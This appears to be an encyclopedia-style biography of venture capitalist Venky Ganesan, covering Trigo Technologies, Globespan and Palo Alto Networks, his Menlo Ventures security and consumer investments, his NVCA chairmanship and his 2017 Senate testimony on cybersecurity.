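# Venky Ganesan: career in venture capital and at Menlo Ventures

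## Education, Trigo Technologies and Globespan, to 2013

Venky Ganesan is an American venture capitalist and a partner at Menlo Ventures, the Silicon Valley firm that first invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2023. Before joining Menlo in 2013, he co-founded the software company Trigo Technologies and invested for Globespan Capital Partners, where his best-known investment was the network security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2016 and 2017 he chaired the National Venture Capital Association, the US industry's trade body.

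### How a venture firm works

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young private companies and hopes that a few will grow enough to pay for the rest. Most of the money comes from outside investors, known as limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families. The firm raises this money in a fund of fixed size that usually runs for about ten years, and it must return to limited partners every few years for a new fund if it wants to keep investing. The limited partners leave the choice of companies to the firm, which charges them a yearly fee and keeps a share of any profit, customarily about a fifth. Globespan's first two funds drew all their money from Japanese investors, as Buyouts reported in *Globespan Capital Going it Alone with $285M Fund*. Its known limited partners also include a Union Carbide employees' pension plan and Indiana's retirement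 system for teachers, according to ONE's *Globespan Capital Partners*, an entry in a Spanish startup directory.

The companies sell shares in rounds: a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on, at rising prices if things go well. One investor leads each round, negotiating the price and terms, usually putting in the most money and often receiving a seat on the company's board. Globespan preferred to lead and take a board seat, according to the fund-data company Preqin. In *Statement of Venky Ganesan*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, Ganesan (2017) compared an investor's work to running a baseball team, where the founders play and the investors coach and manage. In the three weeks before the hearing, he had negotiated a chief executive's pay, talked a young marketing executive into joining one of his companies and urged prospective customers to buy from another.

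Nobody gets any money back until the exit, when another company buys the startup or its shares go on sale on a stock exchange. Ganesan told the senators that, on average, an acquisition comes more than five years after the first venture money and a stock-market listing more than seven. He also cited a count by Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, of more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. It found that 64.8% returned less than the investors had put in, though venture investors' biographies, including his, mostly list investments that did not lose money.

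### Reed, Caltech and first jobs

Ganesan came to the United States from India at 17 on a scholarship to Reed College, a liberal arts college in Oregon. According to an alumni magazine profile (Reed College, 2011), he studied mathematics and economics there for three years, then computer science at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for two. This matches the dual-degree program described in Reed College's *What You'll Study in the Three-Two Engineering Program*, in which students earn a bachelor's degree from each school. He has a B.A. in mathematics–economics from Reed and a B.S. in engineering and applied science, with honors, from Caltech. The Indian engineering university IIT Madras has a page about him on its alumni relations site, but the biography there lists only the Reed and Caltech degrees.

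His first employers were Microsoft, where he was a program manager, and the consultancy McKinsey, where he worked in the Los Angeles and Johannesburg offices. Menlo Ventures' biography of him, *Venky Ganesan*, lists both jobs without dates. The only dates come from an unofficial online copy of his career profile, also headed *Venky Ganesan*, which lists Microsoft in 1993–94 and McKinsey in 1996–98. Reed counts him in the class of 1996, so the dates suggest that he probably spent a year at Microsoft between three years at Reed and two at Caltech. He was about to turn 40 in January 2013, so he would have started at Reed in about 1990 and finished at Caltech in about 1996.

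### Trigo Technologies

In June 1998 Ganesan joined JAFCO Ventures, the American arm of a large Japanese venture firm, as an associate, a junior investing post. He soon left to co-found Trigo, a startup that JAFCO helped set up and supported in its first stage. JAFCO's Boston outpost later became Globespan. This account is from Primack's (2013) Fortune report, *Venky Ganesan leaving Globespan Capital*.

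Trigo sold software for product information management. A toothpaste manufacturer, for example, may keep a tube's price in one computer system, its size and packaging in a second and its description in a third, while every supermarket chain wants the details in its own format. Companies used to handle this with "a hodgepodge of faxes, phone calls, e-mails" and older electronic messages, according to eWeek's *IBM Helps Untangle Supply-Chain Communications* (2004). Trigo's software gathered the details from the separate systems into one central record. If the tube shrank, someone changed the record once, and the new size went from there to retailers through a web portal, or to a checkout scanner or a call center.

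Trigo's deals with Staples, Sony and Unilever were worth seven figures each, according to Murphy (2004), *IBM's Trigo Acquisition*, an analyst's note. Murphy thought the customers were buying control over their own product information, after years in which outside services had come and gone. Retailers were then pressing suppliers to send product data in a shared standard format, but he did not think this explained the sales, because the standard covered only 153 attributes and cheaper products could handle it. Earlier vendors had struggled to build one system for many customers because every company defined its products in its own way.

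In September 2003 Trigo raised $12 million in a Series C round led by Pequot Ventures. Globespan and other existing investors invested again, and Trigo was already profitable, with more than 125 employees (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, 2003). IBM announced on March 9, 2004 that it was buying the company (InternetNews, *IBM Buys Integration Middleware Play*, 2004), which by then had 150 employees. IBM did not disclose the price (CRN, *IBM Acquires Trigo To Extend Integration Products*). According to Menlo's biography, the sale resulted in "a substantial return for all investors". That is plausible for a profitable company with customers of this size, but outsiders cannot check it without the price.

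Sources differ on when Ganesan returned to investing. Primack writes that he rejoined the firm after Trigo's sale to IBM and was later promoted to managing director. Menlo Ventures places Trigo "prior to Globespan", but also lists it among the investments he led at Globespan and says he was on Globespan's investment team "since the firm's inception". The confusion is partly due to the firm's change of name. According to The Org's *Andy Goldfarb*, a biography of the firm's co-founder, it split from JAFCO and took the name Globespan only in 2003. Trigo therefore did come before Globespan, although Ganesan had worked for the same people before co-founding Trigo. It is odder to list a company he co-founded among his investments, but his firm did own part of it.

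The date of his return is harder to establish. If he was on the team when Globespan began in 2003, he must have returned before Trigo's sale in 2004. He was also a managing director by June 2004, three months after IBM's announcement, which leaves very little time for him to have returned and later been promoted. The unofficial profile lists him at Trigo from 1999 to 2001. Those dates would fit if he left the startup early, went back to JAFCO and became a managling director soon after the sale. They would also mean he contributed less to Trigo's growth than Menlo suggests, since the big customers and the profits of 2003 would have come after he left, by which time Tom Reilly was chief executive. However, the only account by a journalist conflicts with the profile, which is a weak source, so the date remains uncertain.

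### Palo Alto Networks

Ganesan returned to Globespan as it was separating from its parent. The firm began raising its first fund as an independent firm in mid-2002, with a target of $240 million, but suspended the effort while it negotiated the split. It eventually raised $285 million. JAFCO stayed on as a limited partner, and the new firm managed $750 million in all, according to Buyouts' *JAFCO Ventures Spins Into Globespan*. Globespan raised its fifth fund, of $320 million, in 2006, and Ganesan's most successful investment came from that fund.

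Palo Alto Networks (2007) announced on June 25 that Globespan had led its $18 million Series B round. The company made firewalls, which sit between an organization's network and the internet and decide which traffic may pass. Standard firewalls at the time decided by port and protocol. A port is a number on each piece of traffic that shows which type of service it is for (web pages conventionally use port 80, email port 25), and a protocol is the set of rules the two computers follow. Allowing all traffic on port 80 was sensible as long as only web pages used it. By the mid-2000s, chat programs, file-sharing tools and internet telephones were also using the web's ports, trying different ports until they found an open one, or hiding inside encrypted connections. An administrator could not close the web's port to keep these programs out without also blocking the web.

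Palo Alto Networks (2007) put its PA-4000 series firewall on sale the same day. The firewall identified which application had produced the traffic, whatever port the traffic used and even when it was encrypted. It recognized more than 400 applications and protocols at launch. Administrators could write rules about applications and people, such as allowing the marketing department to use a particular social network or banning a file-sharing program for everyone. To avoid slowing the network down, the firewall examined each piece of traffic only once, on dedicated hardware. The larger model handled up to 10 gigabits a second and cost $60,000, while the smaller one handled up to 2 gigabits a second and cost $35,000.

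Ganesan defended the design in the funding announcement, arguing that products that sorted traffic by port and protocol could not control applications they could not identify. Investors usually praise the product in such announcements, but customers agreed with him. According to Palo Alto Networks' IPO *Prospectus* (2012), revenue rose from $13.4 million in the 2009 financial year to $118.6 million in 2011, and the company made a profit of $5.3 million in the nine months to April 2012, its first in the period covered.

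Menlo's biography says Ganesan led the investment in Palo Alto Networks. In his Senate testimony he called himself "one of the lead investors", which is more accurate. Two larger venture firms, Greylock and Sequoia, had already funded the company in January 2006, as co-founder Nir Zuk recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Palo Alto Networks*. Globespan led the next round and took part in the Series C, which Lehman Brothers Venture Partners led (Palo Alto Networks, 2008). Just before the stock-market listing, Greylock and Sequoia each held 22.3% of the shares and Globespan held 8.0%, which fell to 7.4% after the company issued new shares.

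Ganesan had sat on the board since May 2007 and served on its audit committee, which oversees the accounts. According to the prospectus, he owned no shares himself and had no vote over Globespan's. Two senior colleagues, Andrew Goldfarb and Barry Schiffman, controlled those votes. The Greylock and Sequoia partners on the board, by contrast, shared control of at least part of their firms' holdings.

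Palo Alto Networks (2012) priced its shares at $42 for the start of trading on July 20, 2012, which made Globespan's 4.9 million shares worth about $207 million. The firm had spent $2.3 million in the Series C and less than the $18 million raised in the Series B. The two rounds therefore cost it no more than about $20 million, and the holding was worth at least ten times that.

### Other Globespan investments

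Accounts of his career repeatedly mention six more companies from these years. The prices come from Menlo's biography and are for whole companies, so Globespan received only part of each.

| Company | Business | Exit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaxo | Online address book | Comcast bought it | Not given |
| Jajah | Cheap phone calls over the internet | Telefónica bought it | $207 million |
| Amobee | Advertising on mobile phones | SingTel bought it | $321 million |
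| Virident | Flash-memory storage for servers | Western Digital bought it | $685 million |
| Redfin | Real estate brokerage; Globespan invested in 2011 | Listed on Nasdaq in 2017 | – |
| oDesk | Online marketplace for freelance work | Became Upwork, which listed on Nasdaq | – |

His role in these investments varies, and accounts of it differ. Menlo now credits him with leading the investments in Redfin and Upwork. The older copy of his biography on the IIT Madras site lists both (Upwork still as oDesk) among private companies where he "led investments or served on the boards". The wording may have changed only because both companies have since gone public, but the older version leaves open whether he led either deal.

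Virident has the highest price in the table but the weakest evidence connecting it to Ganesan. It is missing from Primack's list of his deals and from the longer list of Globespan companies in the unofficial profile, while Goldfarb's biography includes both Virident and Redfin. Two partners can list the same company, because the fund makes the investment and several people may work on it, but adding up both men's records would count the money twice. Plaxo is the opposite case, since Primack lists it and Menlo does not.

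Salesforce also bought Sendia, and IBM bought Exeros, which made data-migration software, in smaller deals. The unofficial profile also lists Kontera, Nominum, MarketLive, StrongMail and several others that Menlo's biography omits. A fair average of his results at Globespan would have to include these companies.

Ganesan told Reed's magazine in 2011 that he looked for idealists who wanted to improve the world and who believed that "by making meaning, they make money".

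### Leaving Globespan

On January 11, 2013, Primack reported that Ganesan was leaving Globespan after nearly 15 years, including his time at Trigo. He planned to stay in Silicon Valley and either start his own fund or join a firm that invested in young companies, but had not decided which. Menlo hired him within six weeks, as The Next Web reported in *Menlo Ventures appoints ex-Globespan Capital Partners MD, Venky Ganesan* (2013). He planned to keep some of his board seats and hand the rest to colleagues.

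Ganesan said he was leaving because he was about to turn 40 and wanted a new challenge. He told Primack that the decision was not specifically related to Globespan's recent difficulties in raising money, and Goldfarb called the parting amicable. Both statements may well be true, but the difficulties were serious for anyone whose job was to make new investments, since Globespan's latest fund was more than six years old. Goldfarb said that the firm would try to raise money again in the next year or two and was concentrating for now on the companies it already owned and "a small handful of new investments". It was also focusing on Boston and had no plans to replace Ganesan in Silicon Valley.

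Poor results do not obviously explain the trouble. Primack, without giving a source, put the 2006 fund's net internal rate of return at over 15%, meaning that after the firm's fees and share of profit, the limited partners' money had grown by roughly that much each year. Some of the gain may have been unrealized, because Globespan sold none of its Palo Alto Networks shares in the 2012 offering. At the offering price, those shares were worth nearly two-thirds as much as the whole $320 million fund, so much of the return probably depended on that one company.

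## Security and consumer investments at Menlo Ventures, from 2013

Menlo Ventures opened in 1976 and became known for investing in data storage, networking and other business technology. It also backed Hotmail, the voice assistant Siri and, shortly before Ganesan arrived, the ride-hailing company Uber. By early 2013 it managed $4 billion, but few founders of consumer startups knew of it, and the firm was trying to change that, according to Xconomy's *Menlo Ventures Steps into the Spotlight* (2013).

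On February 20, 2013, Menlo Ventures (2013) announced that Ganesan was joining as a managing director. The partner who wrote the announcement had known him for six years and praised his record at Globespan, his experience as a founder, and his range as an investor in both consumer and business companies, from seed to late rounds. He wrote that the references from founders and chief executives had impressed Menlo most and that "every single one" would work with Ganesan again, though a hiring announcement would be unlikely to mention a bad reference.

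Shervin Pishevar, the managing director who had won the Uber deal, had given up his post that month to spend more time on his own startup workshop, Sherpa. The Next Web reported that Ganesan was taking over his role, but also that Menlo had been looking for someone for more than a year. Xconomy called the timing a coincidence, though Pishevar's departure left Ganesan with a gap to fill. Before Pishevar joined in 2011, only one of Menlo's managing directors had concentrated on consumer companies.

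Ganesan told Xconomy that one of his business idols was Sidney Weinberg, who built up Goldman Sachs and employed a public relations officer to keep the bank out of the newspapers. He thought venture firms could no longer avoid publicity and had to manage it, because Andreessen Horowitz, a younger rival, had used press coverage to build a brand. Among possible investments, he mentioned technology for working from home and "the last-minute economy", in which people with smartphones stop planning trips, dinners and evenings out in advance. He did not mention security, which became the largest group of investments under his name.

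### Security companies

Ganesan made his first security investment at Menlo alongside his former colleagues at Globespan. The two firms led the $24 million Series A round of Bitsight, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to its law firm, Goodwin Procter (2013). Bitsight (2013) announced on June 5 that Ganesan and a Globespan partner had joined its board.

Bitsight uses information visible from the internet to rate how well organizations protect their computers, without needing their help. A company checking a supplier's security would usually send a questionnaire or pay testers to examine the supplier's systems. That takes time, and the answers soon go out of date. Bitsight first works out which internet addresses and domain names belong to an organization, then looks for signs that machines at those addresses are already infected. Many infected computers regularly contact a server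 for instructions, and a security firm that gains control of the server's address can record every machine that connects.

Bitsight also checks how carefully the organization runs its systems. It looks for old software or weak encryption on public servers, services left open to the whole internet, and email that lacks protection against forgery. It weights all this evidence, adjusts for the organization's size and produces a score from 250 to 900, where higher is better. The score works much like a credit rating, and an insurer or customer can check it without asking the organization anything. The score can't account for weaknesses that are invisible from outside, such as a junior employee being able to copy the whole customer database. It will also be wrong if Bitsight assigns an address to the wrong company.

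In the announcement, Ganesan praised the use of "evidence of outcomes" (Bitsight). An infected machine is an outcome, while a written security policy shows only what a company intends. Bitsight began selling ratings for insurers in 2014, according to its timeline. It had raised $95 million by its $40 million Series C, according to eWeek's *BitSight Raises $40M to Grow Its Security Ratings Service* (2016). The credit-rating agency Moody's bought a minority stake in September 2021, according to the startup database CB Insights. The jobs site Employbl puts that investment at $250 million. Menlo's biography of Ganesan still lists no exit 13 years after the Series A. That is much longer than the averages he gave the Senate.

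Two later security companies were acquired, according to Menlo Ventures. Dedrone detects unauthorized drones. Menlo invested in its Series A in 2016, and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, bought it in 2024. StackRox protected applications on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Menlo joined its Series B in 2020, and the software company Red Hat bought it the next year. The biography gives prices for three of Ganesan's Globespan exits but not for these two, so it is hard to say how well Menlo did on them.

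Menlo also lists no exit for the security companies Abnormal AI and Aurascape, or for these six:

- Sonrai Security (Series B, 2020) tracks which people and programs can reach which data in Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds.
- Strata Identity (Series A, 2020) lets a company manage logins across several clouds and its own machines.
- Cequence Security (Series C, 2021) guards the interfaces through which programs exchange data.
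- Immersive Labs (Series C, 2021) measures and trains employees' security skills.
- Obsidian Security (Series C, 2022) monitors how people use online business software, looking for stolen accounts and leaks.
- Appdome protects mobile apps. Ganesan is on its board, but the biography gives no round or date for the investment.

Strata, Cequence and Immersive Labs are in Ganesan's portfolio but not on any of four published lists of his board seats. He may have led those investments and left the board seats to colleagues, or Menlo may have taken a smaller part in the funding rounds.

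Menlo also lists two infrastructure companies under his name. Avi Networks sold software that spreads incoming requests across a company's servers so that none is overloaded. Companies had often bought special hardware for this, some of it from F5 Networks, one of Menlo's earlier successes. Menlo joined Avi's Series B in 2014, and VMware bought the company in 2019. Unravel Data, which Menlo backed at Series A in 2015, helps companies find out why large data-processing jobs run slowly or fail. It remains in the portfolio.

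### Rover and other consumer companies

Ganesan, in *The story of venture capitalists is too early*, an article in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, set out the idea behind his consumer investments. He looked for something that people owned but seldom used, such as a car, a spare room or a full wardrobe, and for a company that could bring it to market whenever someone wanted it. He expected this to attract new customers as well as take business from existing sellers, and pointed to Uber's passengers who had never considered taking a cab. He also thought that venture capitalists rarely backed stupid ideas and mostly failed through bad timing, so he always asked why a product should succeed now. (The magazine's introduction puts IBM's undisclosed price for Trigo at $200 million, without giving a source.)

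Rover, a Seattle company that matches dog owners with sitters, fits the idea well. Menlo led its $12 million Series C in March 2014, and Ganesan and his colleague Sunil Raman joined the board, according to Xconomy's *Pet Services Boom*. Rover kept 15% of each payment and accepted 12 to 14% of sitter applicants. About 90% of American dog owners used no commercial boarding service, and half of Rover's customers came from this group and had previously relied on friends, family and neighbors. That was good evidence that Rover was enlarging the market, although the figures came from the company. In Menlo Ventures' *Celebrating Rover* (2021), an unnamed partner, probably Ganesan, recalls almost skipping his first meeting with the chief executive, Aaron Easterly. He could not see why a manager of Microsoft's advertising marketplaces wanted to go into pets.

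The private-round values below are estimates from *Rover stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares. The 2021 figure is the value Rover and Nebula Caravel expected Rover's shares to have after the merger, from Simpson Thacher's *Rover and Nebula Caravel Acquisition Corp. Announce $1.35 Billion Merger* (2021). The last figure is from Blackstone (2024).

| Date | Event | Value of Rover |
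|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Series C, led by Menlo | $64 million |
| March 2015 | Series D | $138 million |
| October 2016 | Series E, led by Foundry Group and Menlo | $300 million |
| July 2017 | Series F | $585 million |
| May 2018 | Series G | $926 million |
| August 2021 | Nasdaq listing | $1.63 billion |
| February 2024 | Sale to Blackstone | $2.3 billion |

The table does not show the fall in Rover's share price after it went public. Rover listed by merging with a special-purpose acquisition company, a listed shell that raises cash first and then looks for a business. A year later the shares had lost more than 70%, according to GeekWire's *A year after going public via SPAC, Rover rings the Nasdaq bell*, and they stood at $4.21 on August 17, 2022 (Rover, 2022). Blackstone later paid $11.00 a share, which was 61% above the average price over the previous 90 trading days, according to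 Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blackstone on Agreement to Acquire Rover for $2.3 Billion* (2023).

Rover's value rose about 36-fold between the Series C and the sale, but Menlo's gain was smaller because Rover kept issuing new shares. Forge puts the Series C price at $1.17 a share. If the merger exchanged old shares for new ones roughly one for one, Menlo's first shares were worth about nine times their cost at Blackstone's price. Menlo also bought shares in the next three rounds, at $2.08, $3.63 and $5.52, so its overall multiple was lower. Menlo funds held at least 17.4 million shares in September 2021, according to an ownership filing with the US securities regulator (SEC, 2021). Those shares would have fetched about $190 million from Blackstone, but only about $73 million on that day in August 2022, so Menlo's return depends heavily on when it sold.

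MealPal and Breather also sold spare capacity. MealPal's subscribers pick up cheap lunches from restaurants. Menlo took part in the company's Series B in 2017 and lists no exit. Breather, a Montreal company, rented out small offices and meeting rooms at short notice. It closed all its locations after the pandemic emptied city offices, and in 2021 a rival, Industrious, bought what was left of the company.

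Menlo's page also lists two consumer companies the firm backed in 2012, the year before Ganesan arrived. One is Poshmark, a marketplace for used clothes, which went public in 2021 and later sold itself to the South Korean internet company Naver. Poshmark's chief executive told Xconomy that he had spent more than 20 hours with Pishevar and another managing director, Pravin Vazirani, before choosing Menlo, so the deal was theirs. The other is Machine Zone, a mobile game maker that AppLovin bought in 2020. Ganesan sat on its board for a time, so he may have managed the investment without having made it.

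### Board seats that ended

Menlo's portfolio page gives a flattering picture of his record because it no longer lists several companies. Menlo Ventures' biography from shortly before he chaired the National Venture Capital Association lists him on the boards of Gild, Takipi, UpCounsel and Waterline Data Science, among others. By the time he was chairman, according to IIT Madras, Gild was no longer on the list, Takipi had changed its name to OverOps, and Breather and Dedrone had been added. Menlo Ventures' biography from about 2020 also leaves out OverOps, UpCounsel and Waterline, and the firm has since removed Breather.

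The portfolio on his current page omits all five of these companies. It includes Avi, Machine Zone, Dedrone, StackRox and Rover, whose boards he has also left, and names their buyers. Of the five missing companies, the hedge fund Citadel bought Gild, which made recruiting software. Hitachi Vantara bought Waterline, which cataloged companies' data, and Harness bought OverOps, which traced errors in running software. UpCounsel, an online marketplace for lawyers, announced in 2020 that it would close before a new owner rescued it. Breather and UpCounsel were clearly bad investments for their backers, and the other three may or may not have returned Menlo's money.

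### The Forbes Midas List

Ganesan made the Midas List, Forbes' annual ranking of the 100 best venture capitalists, three years in a row. He ranked 32nd in Forbes' *2013 Midas List* (2013), 57th in 2014, according to Chitnis in The American Bazaar, and 86th in 2015, according to Rediff's *11 PIOs in Forbes's list of best venture capitalists* (2015). The text under his photograph in the Rediff article, about an "IIT alumnus" with 40 investments, seems to describe Navin Chaddha, another investor on the list.

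Forbes compiles the ranking with TrueBridge Capital Partners, which invests in venture funds. Investors submit their own deals. Under the current rules, described on the submission site *Midas List*, a company counts if it was sold or listed at $200 million or more in the past five years, or if it is private and worth at least $400 million. Each deal earns a score based on its value, with extra weight for recent deals, early investments and high multiples. A second score depends on the number of qualifying deals, with more weight for exits. Investors may include deals from a previous firm, and a firm can choose how to split the credit for a deal between two people.

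All three places almost certainly came from Globespan's deals. The 2013 list appeared less than three months after Menlo hired him, and Forbes listed him under both firms. SiliconIndia's *11 Indian-Americans In Forbes Midas's Best Venture Investors* (2014) attributes the next year's place to his bet on Palo Alto Networks. By early 2015, none of the companies he had backed at Menlo had exited, and Rover was worth far less than $400 million. His fall down the list also fits a formula that favors recent deals. Rover's sale in 2024 was large enough to count, but his biography mentions no place after 2015.

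Primack (2013), in *Fool's gold in VC-land*, objected that the ranking mostly ignored what investors had paid for their shares and that points were not deducted for large failures, so a collapse like Breather's would not have lowered Ganesan's score. Primack (2016), in *A Better Way To Rank Venture Capitalists*, added that such rankings paid too little attention to who had made each deal. In 2014 Palo Alto Networks was the most notable investment for both Ganesan and Greylock's Asheem Chandna, who ranked two places above him, although Greylock had invested earlier and owned far more of the company than Globespan.

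## Industry posts and the 2017 Senate testimony

Ganesan chaired the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) for a year from May 2016, serving as the venture industry's spokesman in Washington while he continued to invest for Menlo. NVCA lobbies on taxes, immigration and other laws that affect venture firms and the startups they fund. It also publishes industry statistics and collects money for election campaigns through a political action committee. A full-time president, Bobby Franklin, runs the association from day to day. The chair is a working investor who heads a board of other investors, including a chair-elect who will take over the post. NVCA's *Board of Directors* lists the same arrangement today, with Vineeta Agarwala of Andreessen Horowitz as chair.

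### Chairing the NVCA

The NVCA named Ganesan chair for 2016–2017 on May 5, 2016, at its annual gala in San Francisco. He succeeded Jon Callaghan, whose firm, True Ventures, had announced his one-year term in *Jon Callaghan Appointed Chairman of NVCA*. Private Equity Wire reported that Callaghan had warned lawmakers about the side effects of changing the rules on patent lawsuits.

Ganesan's first priority was to draw attention to startups outside New York, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *NVCA Taps Menlo Ventures' Venky Ganesan as Chairman* (Haggin, 2016). He argued that good founders lived all over America and that those outside these three areas sold shares in their companies for less, so investors would fund them once they noticed. He did not explain why investors had passed up these lower prices until then, even though the prices were widely known. His second priority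 was to open the industry to more people. He complained that founders too often seemed to need a degree from "one of 14 schools" and the right zip code.

Little appears to have changed in a single year. Near the end of Ganesan's term, the NVCA said it was spending more time on regions between the coasts, while also announcing that its head of research would move to San Francisco, "the center of our industry".

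Ganesan spent more of his time on taxes. Venture investors' share of their funds' profits, known as carried interest, counts as a capital gain. In 2016 the top federal rate on it was 23.8%, compared with 43.4% on salaries and other ordinary income. Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump both promised to end the difference. Ganesan telephoned reporters and visited members of Congress, and he says in Xconomy's *Pre-Election Day, VCs And Others Already Lobbying To Keep Low Tax Rate* that he was surprised by how emotional they were about it. "It's basically doubling our tax rate," he complains in Accounting Today's *VCs Contend Their Carried Interest Isn't Like the Other Guys'*. The rate would have risen by about 82%, or almost doubled excluding a 3.8% surtax that applied either way.

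He argued that venture investors wait years for an uncertain reward, and that a higher tax would push them toward hedge funds or real estate. He said well-paid technology workers would be less likely to become investors, fewer new funds would open, and those that did would avoid risky fields such as medicine and clean energy. Xconomy asked whether he would leave the business himself. "No, I would not," he said, explaining that he had already had years of success and was worried about places like Michigan, Oklahoma and Texas, where the industry was still small.

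The NVCA had already retreated to the same position. It used to claim that the tax would sharply reduce venture investment, but Primack (2016) pointed out in *The New Case Against Clinton's and Trump's War on Carried Interest* that no investor would say on the record that they would quit. Franklin now conceded that existing investors would continue, but argued that the tax would discourage the next generation, especially far from Silicon Valley. Primack, who had opposed the tax break for a decade, thought the new argument was clever because most members of Congress represent places far from Silicon Valley.

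The new argument is more plausible than the old one, but neither man offered evidence of how many people would be deterred. Fred Wilson, a New York venture capitalist, had argued in 2010 that pension funds, endowments and rich families would still find people willing to invest their money. That seems right, because the proposal taxed the managers' share and left the limited partners' share alone. Estimates of the cost also varied widely. Ganesan cited a figure of about $2 billion a year, while the tax scholar Victor Fleischer estimated $180 billion over ten years for investment partnerships of every kind.

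The NVCA (2017) was still defending the lower rate in March 2017. Congress kept it that December, after Ganesan's term, but only for investments held longer than three years. Venture funds usually hold theirs longer than that.

On December 1, 2016, the NVCA (2016) wrote to President-elect Trump that large parts of the country had missed out on economic success and proposed entrepreneurship as the remedy. The letter made nine proposals, according to The Hill's *Overnight Tech*, including tax changes to encourage new companies, more federal spending on research, curbs on patent lawsuits and help for startups in poor regions. It also asked for a "Startup Visa" for foreign founders and easier entry for skilled workers, GeekWire reported. The Hill expected that it would be hard to win support for the immigration proposals.

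Trump's executive order of January 27, 2017 barred Syrian refugees indefinitely, all other refugees for 120 days, and citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days. NVCA's *Action Needed* asked members for examples of founders and employees affected by the order, and warned that America's share of the world's venture investment had fallen from over 90% to 54% in twenty years. Ganesan, who had come from India as a student, signed a protest letter along with almost 100 other individual investors, according to Engine's *More than 200 Startups & Investors Push Back Against Immigration Executive Orders*. Engine, a policy group for startups, organized the letter with the NVCA. The letter also opposed a draft order that would have cut back work visas.

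### The Senate testimony

On March 22, 2017, Ganesan testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about new technology and computer security. The other witnesses were from IBM, Intel and the security company Cylance, along with one who had recently left the Pentagon. In an NVCA announcement before the hearing, Franklin said he expected Ganesan to be an "effective messenger" about what venture capital contributed to security. Much of the testimony reads as a case for the industry.

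Ganesan began his written statement with the comparison of investors to baseball coaches, then discussed how often they lose. Besides the 64.8% of financings that lost money, he cited research by Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School that 75% of venture-backed startups fail to return their investors' capital. The 40% figure he had given Xconomy was for startups that never pay venture firms anything. The numbers can all be right, because a company that returns half the money counts toward the 75% but not the 40%.

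Ganesan reported that venture investors had put $14.6 billion into more than 740 security companies since 2010, with a peak of $3.52 billion in 2015. The total doesn't show how much safer this spending made anyone. His list of inventions by venture-backed companies, including Netscape's encryption for web traffic and Palo Alto Networks' firewall, was better evidence. But he overstated his case when he told the committee that every major security company was "funded and created in America", since Check Point, the first inventor on his own list, is Israeli.

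He thought two developments had made the old defenses inadequate. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, attacked industrial controllers not connected to the internet, which meant that dams and power plants were at risk. Other malicious software could hide in a company's network for months while it copied data. He also worried about cheap connected devices. In October 2016, attackers took over huge numbers of webcams and similar gadgets and used them to overwhelm Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, which made Amazon and The New York Times hard to reach. He considered quantum computers, which might one day break common encryption, a much less urgent threat.

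His first recommendation was to change how the government buys software. The rules were designed for finished products, but vendors run modern security software in the cloud and update it constantly. Two programs, In-Q-Tel and DIUx, helped startups sell to the defense side of government but not to civilian agencies. When Senator Jerry Moran asked for details, Ganesan named two obstacles in a written reply, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Promises and Perils of Emerging Technologies for Cybersecurity* (2018). Companies estimated that certification under FIPS, the federal standards for encryption and related technology, cost millions of dollars. Approval under FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services, took over two years. He proposed a lighter process for companies with revenue under $1 billion.

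This would have helped agencies buy newer products, and it would also have helped Menlo, which owned stakes in companies of this kind. But FIPS and FedRAMP are themselves security checks. Ganesan did not specify whether the lighter process would keep the checks and only make them cheaper and faster, which matters because he had told Senator Maria Cantwell that some of the major hacks came through compromised suppliers.

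He also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to update its voluntary security guidelines regularly and create tests for comparing products. He opposed making such standards compulsory because attackers change their methods faster than regulators can write rules. When Senator Edward Markey described a voluntary label that would rate devices from one to five stars, Ganesan objected to that too, saying that well-meant rules burden small companies and that he preferred market-driven initiatives. Markey replied that "the market's had years to do something". Markey had the stronger argument, because a label is meant to help buyers judge security, and Ganesan had said in his own statement that buyers of connected devices knew too little to demand good security and had no well-established certification to go by.

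A little later he suggested the ratings company Bitsight to Senator Deb Fischer as a market solution, and disclosed that Menlo had funded it. He also cited Bitsight in his statement as an example of public and private money working together. Two MIT graduate students applied for a small National Science Foundation grant in 2011, Menlo invested two years later, and by 2017 the company had 225 employees and more than 700 customers.

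His other market solution was insurance, which would spread the cost of a disastrous breach over many companies, as it does with hurricanes. Insurers would charge less to customers who followed NIST's guidelines. Bitsight was already selling ratings to insurers, so Menlo stood to gain from this too, though that does not make it a bad idea. His written answers went further than his remarks at the hearing. He told Senator John Thune, the committee's chairman, that security policy should avoid mandatory measures, but told Markey that the government should require suppliers of connected devices to follow the guidelines, keep their products updated and carry insurance. For suppliers to power grids and other critical infrastructure, he recommended "mandating cyberinsurance coverage". The answers are partly compatible, since a government can set conditions for its own purchases without regulating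 everyone, but the rule for infrastructure would be regulation in any ordinary sense.

Ganesan also wanted legal protection for companies that share data on attacks, which many kept secret for fear of lawsuits. Congress had passed a law on this in 2015, which IBM's witness called a helpful first step. Steve Grobman of Intel pointed out that every company wants to receive such information but has little reason to give it away, a problem that legal protection would not solve. Ganesan's remaining recommendation was a national academy for "cyberwarriors", modeled on the Naval Academy and on Talpiot, an Israeli program that recruits talented high school students. For ordinary security jobs, he thought 12 to 18 months at a community college would be enough.

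### His claims about AI

Ganesan described AI to the senators as a field with real but narrow successes. Cheap cloud computing, better algorithms and huge data sets had produced programs that could win at chess and Go and help steer cars. Investment had grown too, with 21 security companies using AI raising $417 million in 2015 and 2016, compared with $191 million for such companies in the previous nine years. These companies still received only about 7% of the venture money that went into security in 2016.

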